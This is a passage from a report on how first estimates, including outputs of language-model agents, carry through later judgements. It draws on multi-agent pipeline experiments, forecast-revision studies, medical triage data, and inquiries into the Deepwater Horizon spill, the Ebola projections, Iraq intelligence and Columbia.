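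If every agent starts at 50,000 litres, simple averaging leaves the group there. But if training inclines each agent towards 60,000 and the weight on that inclination, β, is 0.34, close to the values that Pokharel and Dantu estimated, the group moves to 53,400 in the first round. This shift helps only if the inclination is more accurate than the starting figure. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the model to 90 debates about medical diagnoses. It predicted new debates better than simple averaging did for Llama-3.1-70B, but on average it did not for Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b.

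### Errors in agent pipelines

In a pipeline, agents work one after another instead of debating. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed 346 false numbers through a pipeline that produces financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. The false numbers entered after the extraction step. Most were amounts that Singh and Pawar had shifted by 15 to 40 per cent, a range that includes the 23 per cent error in the brigade's forecast.

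GPT-4o, which was not part of the pipeline, then looked for suspicious claims without knowing the true figures. It detected 72 per cent of the errors in the researcher's output, 60 per cent in the analyst's, 53 per cent in the writer's and 51 per cent in the reviewer's. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to find as agents turn figures into calculations and prose. But some errors may instead have disappeared along the way. In a second version of the pipeline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39 per cent of the false numbers were missing from the final report even without checks.

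Newer models still had the problem. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of five models at the first step, found 87 per cent of the errors. All the models found false percentages more often than false dollar amounts, which tended to look plausible.

The second version also tested where to place an automatic check:

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| False numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
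| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of the false numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to timing, but the earlier checks also passed corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could only detect errors. A final check that could send a report back might have done much better. The checks also compared numbers with known reference values, which exist for a company's past costs but not for next week's fuel consumption.

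Repeating the same check added little. The first check caught 75.4 per cent of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9 per cent. Three independent checks with the same individual detection rates would have caught about 89 per cent. Even after a check had caught an error, the next agent sometimes failed to use the correction and left a gap in the report.

Errors that researchers did not plant can also carry through several steps of a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its visible effect. In runs of one system, Magentic-One, evidence that contradicted the error was available but unused 90 per cent of the time. We cannot estimate from this sample how often agents catch errors, because it excluded successful runs, including any in which an agent noticed an error and recovered.

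None of these experiments used a military staff. The closest to one is the travel-planning team in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026). One agent wrote the itinerary, another booked transport and a third advised on weather and restaurants. The researchers gave the booking agent the wrong destination and airport, and gave the adviser the weather for the wrong month. When an agent reported a teammate's error, for example by writing "the booking uses the wrong airport", the automatic judge could mistakenly count the report as a new error and mark the agent down.

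## Records of forecasts and diagnoses revised by successive people

Researchers who plant a false number in an experiment know the correct number and which participants saw each one. Records from working institutions lack this control because nobody assigned the first figure at random, but they cover years of real revisions by people who knew the subject and faced the consequences.

### Testing forecasts for slow revision

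Economists often forecast the same quantity, such as next year's growth, several times and revise the figure as news comes in. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a way to tell whether they revise it fast enough. He called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available at the time. Outsiders rarely know what information a forecaster had, so Nordhaus tested a weaker condition that can be checked using only the forecaster's own earlier forecasts. If a forecaster has already used all the old news, only fresh news can change the forecast, and nobody can predict fresh news. One revision should therefore not help predict the next. A tendency to keep revising in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is still absorbing old news.

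Suppose a report on Monday justifies raising the brigade's fuel forecast from 50,000 to 65,000 litres a day, and no new information arrives for the rest of the week. One supply officer raises the forecast by the full amount at once, while another closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap each day.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt officer's revision | +15,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
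| Slow officer's revision | +6,000 | +3,600 | +2,160 | +1,296 |
| Slow officer's forecast | 56,000 | 59,600 | 61,760 | 63,056 |

Each of the slow officer's revisions is 0.6 times the one before. Nordhaus's test estimates this number, λ, from many sequences of forecasts:

revision = constant + λ × previous revision

Efficient forecasts have a λ of zero. A colleague who knew that the slow officer's λ was 0.6 could correct the forecast on Monday evening by adding the remaining revisions, which will total 6,000 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 9,000 litres. This raises the forecast from 56,000 to 65,000 litres.

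An efficient forecaster will make four revisions in the same direction about one time in eight by chance, so a single run of four rises proves little. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and also found that forecasters absorbed news slowly.

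Nordhaus offered a psychological explanation. *Information Rigidities in Economic Growth Forecasts* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2013) quotes his remark that "we tend to break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly".

But the slow officer could also have believed in 65,000 litres from Monday on and still raised the forecast in four steps. An officer who raises a forecast by 15,000 litres overnight admits that the old one was badly wrong, and will look worse if the figure has to come down again on Tuesday, while four modest rises look like steady work. Nordhaus and Durlauf thought their results fitted forecasters who dislike appearing inconsistent. If the officer held back for that reason, the officer's judgement needs no correction, but the commander doesn't hear it until Thursday.

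### Why average forecasts move in runs

Some of the apparent slowness comes from averaging forecasts. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, analysed 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, mostly by banks and research institutes. Shortly before the end of the year being forecast, λ for the country averages was 0.37 in advanced economies and 0.41 in emerging ones. λ was far lower for individual forecasters.

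An average forecast can keep moving in the same direction even if everyone weighs the evidence correctly. Suppose many officers start from a forecast of 50,000 litres when the truth is 65,000, and each receives one report a day that the others don't see. The reports are right on average and have independent errors, and each is as reliable as the starting figure. The best forecast then gives equal weight to the starting figure and every report so far. The officers' average is 57,500 litres on the first day, then 60,000, 61,250 and 62,000 on the next three. It keeps rising because each officer is slowly learning what the group already knew on the first day. If they had pooled their reports that day, their forecast would have been close to 65,000.

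One section is normally responsible for a staff's fuel forecast, so the results for individual forecasters are more relevant to a headquarters. These results are also less consistent, so slow revision is common but not universal. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites work by Bordalo and colleagues in which individual forecasters typically overreacted to news, although their average forecast underreacted. At the International Monetary Fund, Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues found that revisions of growth forecasts for a given time horizon did not correlate from one edition to the next.

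Where it occurs, an outsider can sometimes correct for it. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) cites Xie and Hsu, who used Nordhaus's regression to correct the Taiwanese government's growth forecasts. It also tests other corrections on the Bank of Korea's forecasts, and one standard method consistently failed to improve them. A staff would need many past revisions to correct its fuel forecasts this way, and few operations last long enough to produce them.

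### Staff who adjust a computer's forecast

Nordhaus's test measures how slowly people move away from the last forecast, whether it came from a model, a colleague or themselves. Companies that forecast sales by computer keep a more useful record, because they store the machine's figure next to their staff's replacement. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies. Three were manufacturers, of medicines, food and cleaning products, and the fourth was a large retailer.

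The working paper behind that article, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes a process much like staff work. Software first projected each product's sales from past sales. People from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met and compared the projection with what they knew about promotions, customers or the weather. They agreed on a final forecast, which senior managers did not change.

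Staff at the three manufacturers adjusted 63, 92 and 61 per cent of their monthly forecasts. The retailer's staff adjusted only 14 per cent of weekly forecasts in one product group and 8 per cent in another, but they had little time for each forecast. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that four people there were responsible for over 26,000 forecasts a week.

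The table shows how far staff moved the computer's figure and what this did to the median error, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustments | Median size | Error of the computer's forecast | Error after adjustment | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 14% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 33% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
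| Retailer, downward | 27% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

Downward adjustments improved forecasts at all the companies. The medians for the manufacturers understate the risk of upward adjustments, because some were huge mistakes. With the most extreme values removed, upward adjustments at the manufacturers raised the mean error from 29 to 40 per cent. Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference between upward and downward adjustments to optimism. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points overall, and would have reduced it by more than 20 points if staff had made only the downward ones.

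The retailer's results were also poor because its staff often raised a forecast to a stock level that would rarely run out, but still called the higher number a forecast. If the computer predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to be safe. A military staff could easily do the same with fuel. If a supply officer adds a margin to the forecast without labelling it, the next section may mistake the total for expected consumption and add its own margin.

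#### Changes that served no purpose

Large adjustments were more useful than small ones, probably because people need a good reason to make a large one. At the manufacturers, 74 per cent of the larger upward adjustments were in the right direction, but only 55 per cent of the smaller ones were, little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some forecasters made small changes just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, and approve the later ones with little scrutiny as they tire.

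Staff also found explanations for random movements in sales. They might attribute a rise two months ago to customers stocking up before a price increase. If customers hadn't stocked up before the previous increase, someone could attribute that to high interest rates. Because the forecasters had an explanation for every movement, they became too confident that they could improve on the computer's forecasts.

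The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time. None of the four companies kept an effective record of why staff made each change, so nobody could later tell informed corrections from tweaks.

#### Did they stay too close to the computer?

Needless changes are the opposite of what one would expect from people who cling to a machine's number. The working paper's figures also allow a more direct check for anchoring. If staff changed forecasts by the right amount, actual sales should land beyond their new figure about half the time (above it after an upward adjustment, below it after a downward one). If anchoring made them stop too soon, this should happen more than half the time. At the manufacturers, it happened after 34 per cent of upward adjustments and 47 per cent of downward ones, so staff who changed the computer's figure more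 often moved it too far, or in the wrong direction, than not far enough.

A regression in the same paper suggests the opposite. Fildes and colleagues tested whether weighting the available figures differently would have reduced the remaining errors. They split the data by direction of adjustment and by company, treating the retailer's two product groups separately. In seven of the ten sets, staff had given the computer's forecast too much weight. However, the regression had no constant term, so a general habit of forecasting too high could look like excessive trust in the computer. The evidence is clearest at the food manufacturer, where giving more weight to the latest sales and less to the computer's forecast would have improved the forecasts.

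People can overreact to news and still inherit the machine's error. Suppose a tool forecasts 60,000 litres a day, although recent consumption suggests 55,000. A planned attack will add 10,000, so the brigade will need 65,000. The supply officer expects the attack to add 15,000, adds this to the tool's figure and reports 75,000. The officer has raised the forecast by 15,000 litres when the right increase was 5,000. Yet half of the 10,000-litre error in the final figure comes from the tool's baseline, which the officer never questioned.

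Leaving a forecast unchanged can also be a mistake. The manufacturers' staff mostly chose well, because the computer's median error was 14 per cent on the forecasts they left alone and about 20 per cent on those they adjusted. But they also left a few very bad forecasts unchanged, which raised the mean error for that group to 61 per cent. Repeating the previous month's sales would have given a mean error of 38 per cent.

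The data come from 2003 to 2005, and the software used simple methods such as weighted averages of past sales. It did not account for coming promotions, so staff had an obvious reason to adjust its forecasts. An AI forecast may already include the promotion, in which case adjusting for it counts it twice. An officer who raises an AI fuel forecast because of mountain roads likewise needs to know whether the forecast already accounts for them.

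### A diagnosis in the triage note

In an emergency department, the first judgement usually comes from a nurse, who writes down why the patient has come. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined whether this note influences the doctor who sees the patient next, using data from 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had congestive heart failure on record and had come in short of breath. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs.

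The nurse's note mentioned heart failure as well as shortness of breath in 4.1 per cent of visits. The table compares these visits with the others after adjustment for differences between the patients.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
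| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested for a clot less often when the note mentioned heart failure, by 4.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 5.7), or about a third. This looks like an error because the rates of clots found over 30 days were almost the same whether or not the note mentioned heart failure (last row). If the mention had been a good reason to worry less about clots, fewer of these patients should have turned out to have one. Ly and colleagues conclude that the doctors found the clots later than they could have.

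The mention of heart failure in a note was not randomized. Patients whose notes mentioned it had more severe heart disease, and fewer of them had a rapid heartbeat, recent cancer or an earlier clot, all of which make a clot more likely. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same doctor. They could not adjust for information missing from the hospital's records, such as swollen legs or a nurse's memory that a patient's heart failure often flares up. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart trouble had returned, in which case the doctor would have been responding to the patient rather than the note.

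The numbers behind the delayed diagnoses are small. About 4,400 notes mentioned heart failure. Before adjustment, doctors found a clot in the emergency department in 0.05 per cent of those visits, or about two patients, compared with about eleven at the rate for the other visits. The 30-day comparison is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 more. The patients with heart failure in the note could therefore have had a risk about a fifth lower, which would justify some reduction in testing but probably not a reduction of a third. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

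Whether this counts as anchoring depends partly on the definition. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) accept that earlier research on anchoring used numbers and that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates anchoring, in which a first impression carries too much weight, from confirmation bias, in which it leads people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. By that distinction, ordering fewer tests for a clot looks more like confirmation bias.

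For a staff, the effect on testing may be the most important part of the study. The supply officers in the earlier examples had the right evidence but gave it too little weight. A reassuring machine estimate could stop a staff from collecting the evidence. If the tool estimates that the brigade has plenty of fuel, nobody may ask the battalions to measure their tanks. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. In a headquarters, this would mean briefing the underlying figures before the tool's conclusion.

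Other medical records are harder to interpret. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes a registry study by Lucas and colleagues of patients whom hospitals first placed on ordinary wards and then moved to intensive care within 48 hours. Where the diagnoses did not match, anchoring was the most prominent bias in the 2019 cases. Because the study included only patients who had got worse, it left out everyone whose doctor kept to the first diagnosis and was right, so it cannot show how often sticking to a first diagnosis is a mistake.

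### Anchoring, trust and the cost of a change

It is difficult to infer a person's reasons from a revised figure. Suppose a junior auditor estimates that a company will never collect £2.0 million of what its customers owe. The manager who reviews the junior's working papers sees evidence for £2.6 million but signs off £2.2 million.

The file would show the same number in any of three cases. The manager may have anchored on the junior's figure. The manager may also be right to trust someone who spent two weeks on the accounts. If the variance of the junior's errors is half that of the manager's quick reading, and their errors are independent, the junior's figure should get two-thirds of the weight and £2.2 million is the best estimate. Or the manager may believe in £2.6 million but want to avoid reopening the accounts and arguing with the client.

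| Why the manager stops at £2.2 million | Private estimate | Response to learning that the junior used the wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | £2.2 million | Still stays too close to £2.0 million |
| Justified trust | £2.2 million | Moves to about £2.6 million |
| Cost of changing the figure | £2.6 million | Changes the figure only if the error now seems worth the trouble |

The number and size of changes give some indirect evidence of how much effort each one took. If every change takes a lot of effort, people should make few changes, and large ones. The manufacturers' staff made many small ones, so changing a number must have taken them little effort. The growth forecasts are more ambiguous. Dovern and colleagues found that forecasters often changed their figures little or not at all, which could mean that a revision took effort or that there was no news.

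In a headquarters, correcting the fuel forecast takes far more work once a convoy order depends on it. An officer who revises it too little on day five may therefore be avoiding that work, even if the tool's original number no longer influences their judgement.

A staff could separate these cases by having the officer log a private estimate before entering the official one. If the officer logs 65,000 litres but gives 57,500 in the briefing, training against anchoring would not help, and the staff would do better to make the convoy plan easier to change. If both figures are 57,500, the staff still has to check the tool's past accuracy before it can call the officer's caution a bias.

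## Official inquiries into first estimates that shaped later plans

Forecasting databases seldom record the reasons for their figures. Official investigators can read emails and interview the people who handled a number, so they can often establish who knew what, and when. The four cases here are an oil spill, an epidemic, an intelligence estimate and a space shuttle accident. Computer models produced the first figures in the epidemic and the shuttle accident. People made the estimates in the other two cases, but a machine estimate could pass through an organisation in the same way.

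### Deepwater Horizon: 5,000 barrels a day

On 20 April 2010 an explosion wrecked the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed from the well until 15 July. Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wrote two draft papers on the spill, relying partly on confidential interviews. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* traces the official estimates of the flow, and *Stopping the Spill* describes the attempts to close the well.

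On the morning of 22 April, shortly before the rig sank, the Coast Guard told journalists that the rig was leaking 8,000 barrels of oil a day (a barrel is about 159 litres). The next day Rear Admiral Mary Landry, who led the federal response, said that no oil was leaking. Underwater vehicles had inspected the wellhead by then, but not the whole riser, the long pipe that had connected the well to the rig. By 24 April they had found two leaks in the riser. The Coast Guard and BP then gave an estimate of up to 1,000 barrels a day, which apparently came from BP without supporting documents.

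On 26 April a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) emailed an unsolicited one-page note to Landry's scientific adviser. He had judged by eye how fast the oil was leaving the end of the riser. He assumed an opening 40 centimetres wide, a speed of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil:

π × (20 cm)² × 15 cm/s × 0.5 ≈ 9,400 cm³ of oil a second ≈ 5,100 barrels a day

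This estimate was one person's arithmetic, not a machine's, and he called it very rough. His note put the speed between 7 and 30 centimetres a second, which corresponds to 2,400 to 10,200 barrels a day, and he did not explain why he chose 15 centimetres. He also left out the second leak. He told the adviser that the flow might exceed 10,000 barrels a day, and he wanted to warn officials that 1,000 was far too low.

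On 28 April Landry announced that NOAA experts believed the flow "could be as much as 5,000 barrels". A figure from the middle of the scientist's range had become an upper limit. The figure remained the official estimate for 29 days.

#### Evidence that the figure was too low

Conflicting estimates appeared almost at once. On 27 April John Amos, who ran the website SkyTruth, used satellite images to estimate 5,000 to 20,000 barrels a day. On 1 May the oceanographer Ian MacDonald used a Coast Guard map of the slick to estimate 26,500 barrels a day. Estimates based on a slick's appearance are unreliable because the thickness of the oil is hard to judge from the air, but both men published their assumptions.

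Better evidence came on 12 May, when BP released thirty seconds of video of the leak. Within a day three scientists had used it to estimate the flow of oil and gas from the end of the riser. If half of that flow was oil, as people then believed, their estimates came to 25,000 to 50,000 barrels a day, 10,000 to 50,000, and about 36,000. Steven Wereley of Purdue University made the last estimate with a computer program that tracks billows in the plume from frame to frame, so in this case a computer helped to challenge the official number. BP replied that nobody could estimate the flow accurately.

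The most direct evidence could have come much earlier. On 1 May BP contacted the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution about diagnostic work that would have included measuring the flow, but cancelled it to focus on a containment dome. Woods Hole took its measurements on 31 May and eventually calculated a flow of 59,200 barrels of oil a day, nearly a third of it from the leak that the NOAA scientist had left out.

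By then, data from BP's own equipment had contradicted the official figure. On 25 May, a tube BP had inserted into the riser was collecting 8,000 barrels of oil a day, while more oil visibly escaped around it.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, without documents |
| 28 April | Up to 5,000 | The NOAA scientist's note |
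| 27 May | 12,000–25,000 | Mainly lower limits from video |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Pooled ranges from six experts |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Several methods, including a new pressure sensor |
| 2 August | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings from the cap that closed the well |

Every revision after 25 April was upward, a pattern that, under Nordhaus's test, suggests forecasters are slow to update. But the scientists' data also improved each time, so the pattern alone doesn't show that they were clinging to old figures.

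The way officials published the estimates explains some of the delay. The range of 27 May came from a new government team, the Flow Rate Technical Group. Each of its video analysts had produced a minimum, and the top of the range, 25,000, was the highest of those minimums. Several analysts had also produced maximums above 50,000, which the group did not release. The Interior Department's press release, *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing*, did mention lower bounds, but a reader who saw only the title and the range would have taken 25,000 for the worst plausible case.

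On 10 June the government also published Woods Hole's first result, 0.12 to 0.23 cubic metres of oil and gas a second, which equals about 65,000 to 125,000 barrels a day. Journalists ignored it, apparently because it was given in cubic metres a second rather than barrels a day.

The estimate of 15 June was a compromise. A team under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, had used the new sensor to calculate a flow of about 60,000 barrels a day. In a conference call, Chu's team and the Flow Rate Technical Group agreed to announce a joint range, with the lower end based on the group's work. The public therefore received the best-supported figure as the top of a range with a midpoint of 47,500.

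Later work supported the August figures. In 2011 the Interior Department's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* left them unchanged, and the *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) put the flow at roughly 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day. BP argued in 2010 that the government's total was 20 to 50 per cent too high. Even half that total would average nearly 30,000 barrels a day, about six times the estimate that had stood for a month.

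#### What depended on the figure

The low estimate may have done little damage to the clean-up at the sea surface. Responders told the commission's staff that they had prepared for a worst case and not for 5,000 barrels a day. BP's drilling permit gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, an update on 23 April gave 64,000 to 110,000, and by early May BP had lowered its figure to 60,000. Since these figures were close to the true flow or above it, the staff could not conclude that the official estimate had harmed the clean-up. They did find that it had reduced public trust in the government, partly because officials kept saying that they were preparing for the worst without giving a number.

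The staff thought that the lack of an accurate estimate may have hindered the work at the sea floor. On 6 May BP began lowering a steel dome over the larger leak to funnel oil up to a ship. BP had publicly predicted that the dome would capture about 85 per cent of the oil. The ship could process only 15,000 barrels a day, so the prediction could hold only if the total flow was below about 17,600 barrels a day. At a flow of 60,000 barrels a day, the ship could have processed a quarter of the oil.

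The dome failed before it was in place, because gas and cold seawater formed an icy slush that clogged it. Officials partly blamed the size of the flow. But BP's managers said no other ship was available, so a better estimate might not have changed the plan. Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, recalled that nobody at the company believed the flow exceeded 13,000 to 14,000 barrels a day.

The estimate mattered more for the "top kill" of 26 to 28 May, in which BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the well to force the oil back down. BP's head of engineering recalled that the method was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. Engineers from US national laboratories had used the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day in their own model and calculated that BP would need to pump more than 20 barrels of mud a minute. On the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior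 official that it would not work if the flow was above 13,000 barrels a day. The official replied that the government was about to publish a new estimate with a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000. The engineer thought there might be some margin, and BP went ahead. The operation failed even though BP pumped up to 80 barrels of mud a minute.

BP told the government that the attempt had failed most likely because the mud escaped sideways through damaged pressure-relief disks deep in the well. If so, closing the well at the top could force oil through the surrounding rock and up through the sea floor, so BP and the government gave up on capping the well and turned to collecting the oil. Several government scientists later told the commission's staff that a flow far above 5,000 barrels a day was the more likely cause of the failure. Similarly, a brigade supply officer who hears that vehicles have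 run out of fuel might search for a leaking tank because the forecast showed enough fuel.

The staff had to rely on recollections here, which did not all agree. One contractor said the flow rate had no bearing on the top kill, but the staff found nobody else who thought so. An accurate figure would not necessarily have led BP to cap the well sooner. Government scientists considered the damaged disks a plausible explanation, and one official worried that the equipment on the sea floor, which was already leaning, could not bear more weight.

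#### A group that nearly reopened the well

By July BP had a cap that could close the well, and the two sides agreed on rules for testing it. If the pressure stayed below 6,000 pounds per square inch, oil was probably leaking into the rock and BP had to reopen the well within six hours. The test could run for 24 hours if the pressure was between 6,000 and 7,500, and for 48 hours if it was higher.

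BP closed the cap on the afternoon of 15 July, and the pressure rose to just over 6,600. When government scientists met to discuss the reading, one reported that, according to his model, it indicated a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. The discussion then turned firmly against keeping the well closed. After an hour and a half the advisers agreed that BP should reopen it, and apparently nobody had argued against this.

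Coast Guard Admiral Kevin Cook reminded the decision-makers that they had foreseen such a reading and allowed 24 hours for it. That night Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey, who was in California, built a new model from a colleague's phone photo of the pressure curve. The model accounted for the pressure without a significant leak. The expected 7,500 had come from an incomplete picture of the oil reservoir and a faulty gauge. The next morning Hsieh and BP each presented their explanations, and the group kept the well closed and never had to reopen it.

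This episode resembles a staff meeting about a machine estimate more closely than anything else in the two papers. A model's output came early in the discussion, and the group moved towards it together. But the advisers also had good reason to be cautious, because an underground blowout could have released far more oil than the spill already had. The physicist Richard Garwin, the most forceful of them, had opposed the test before there was any reading to discuss, so the model may have strengthened a fear the group already had.

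### Ebola: a projection with a condition

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections for the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The modellers used EbolaResponse, a spreadsheet model that Meltzer (2014) describes as an aid to planning disease control. They projected about 8,000 cases in the two countries by the end of September if trends continued without more effective interventions. Because many cases went unreported, they also multiplied their figures by about 2.5, which raised the September estimate to 21,000.

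CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) gives the famous projection of about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases, if there were no further interventions or changes in people's behaviour.

Going from 8,000 to 550,000 cases in 112 days means doubling about every 18 days. If cases had doubled every 23 days, the total would have been about 235,000, less than half as many. The growth rate therefore mattered about as much as the correction for unreported cases, but the two published totals differed only in the correction.

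CDC included the condition in its text, but many readers saw the number without it. *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014), a blog post from the day after publication, notes that most news reports led with the worst case and put the caveats much lower. CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, had pointed out that the data were a month old and that the projection did not include recent or future interventions.

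When CDC published the projection, the US military was already preparing to build treatment units in Liberia. President Obama had announced 17 units with 100 beds each a week earlier, on 16 September. The published figure therefore cannot have prompted that announcement, although officials may have seen earlier results from the model. New cases in Liberia fell sharply during the autumn, before most of the units opened. The military built fewer and smaller units than planned, and most of them never treated an Ebola patient. By 20 January, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,000 cases.

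After cases fell short of the projection, CDC explained in its *Questions and Answers* (January 2015) that the earlier figures showed what could happen if nobody acted to slow the epidemic. Since then, governments and aid groups had built treatment units, handed out kits for home care and taught communities how to avoid infection, and people had changed their behaviour. On this view, the low number of cases doesn't refute the projection, because the projection assumed no such action. The projection may even have prompted some of that action.

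This is a fair reply, but nobody can fully test it, because we can't observe what would have happened if CDC had published nothing. Most of the American-built units opened after the fall in Liberia had begun, which suggests that they could not have caused it. Safer burials and other changes in behaviour could have, but many Liberians had seen the disease in their own communities and did not need a forecast to persuade them to make those changes.

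The empty beds do not prove that the planners overreacted either. If a missing bed does far more harm than a spare one, planners should order more beds than they expect to need, as in the newsvendor problem. For the spread of an estimate, what matters is how quickly the plan changes once the condition fails. CDC updated its model, and its *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* calls such updates a necessary part of planning the response. A modeller can enter new data in a spreadsheet in an afternoon, but a treatment unit is harder to cancel once engineers have shipped materials and cleared a site.

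### Iraq: judgements built on judgements

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. One key judgement was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, searches found no stockpiles of either. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examines how the agencies reached their conclusions.

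The committee found that some assessments suffered from "layering", which it defined as building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, without substantial new reporting. It accepted that analysts often need to reason this way, but objected when they did not carry the uncertainty of the earlier judgements into the new assessment.

Its clearest example concerns chemical weapons and has three layers:

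1. Analysts judged that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of activity involving chemical or biological weapons.
2. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely on that basis, the estimate concluded that Iraq had resumed production and held as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year.

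If each step had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

The true probability of a stockpile could be higher, because Iraq might have had one regardless of what the truck was doing. But a reader who saw only the last step could not tell how much it depended on the truck.

The estimate included some qualifications. In its section on the stockpile, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" and used the words "probably" and "possibly". But the key judgements, which busy readers see first, stated that Iraq "has" the weapons. The committee also found that the uncertainty expressed in the estimate was sometimes one-sided. For example, the agencies warned that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's programmes, but not that the programmes might be dormant.

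A similar chain supported the claim that most parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. The claim depended mainly on a judgement that Iraq had mobile production units. Most of the reporting on those units came from one source, codenamed Curve Ball, whom the US agencies could not question directly. Some officials at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) doubted the credibility of sources on the mobile units, but the agency did not send the relevant cables to most biological weapons analysts elsewhere.

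#### Contrary evidence and the search for more

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, a month after the estimate. They visited a vaccine institute that the estimate had listed as a site for producing biological agents and found no sign of such work. Many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. Iraq had also tried to buy aluminium tubes, which it said were for artillery rockets. Nuclear inspectors found that the tubes fitted this explanation, but the CIA still held that they were for enriching uranium.

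The presumption also affected what evidence the agencies collected. They asked their human sources where Iraq kept its weapons and how many it was making, but not whether it had any. When sources said the weapons did not exist, analysts tended to assume they were lying or poorly informed. The agencies had formal methods for challenging an assumption, such as having a team argue the opposite case, but the committee found no sign that anyone had used them on this one. It attributed much of this to groupthink, in which members of a group conform to what they believe is its consensus. It found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations.

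According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research organisation, US assessments of Iraq before 2002 were generally accurate and cautious, and the October 2002 estimate departed from them dramatically. Analysts would have done better to stay close to their own earlier figures, so anchoring on a first estimate is too simple an explanation. They carried forward an expectation, which came partly from Iraq's record of deception and partly from their own failure to notice how far its nuclear programme had advanced before 1991.

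With layering, each analyst could also add to the error without misjudging a number, by drawing a reasonable conclusion from a report that left out how weak its evidence was. The same happens when a commander hears that the brigade has fuel for ten days but not how weak the evidence for that estimate is.

### Columbia: an alarming estimate that people discounted

In the last case, people gave a computer's estimate too little weight. About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam could have cut into the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles were thick.

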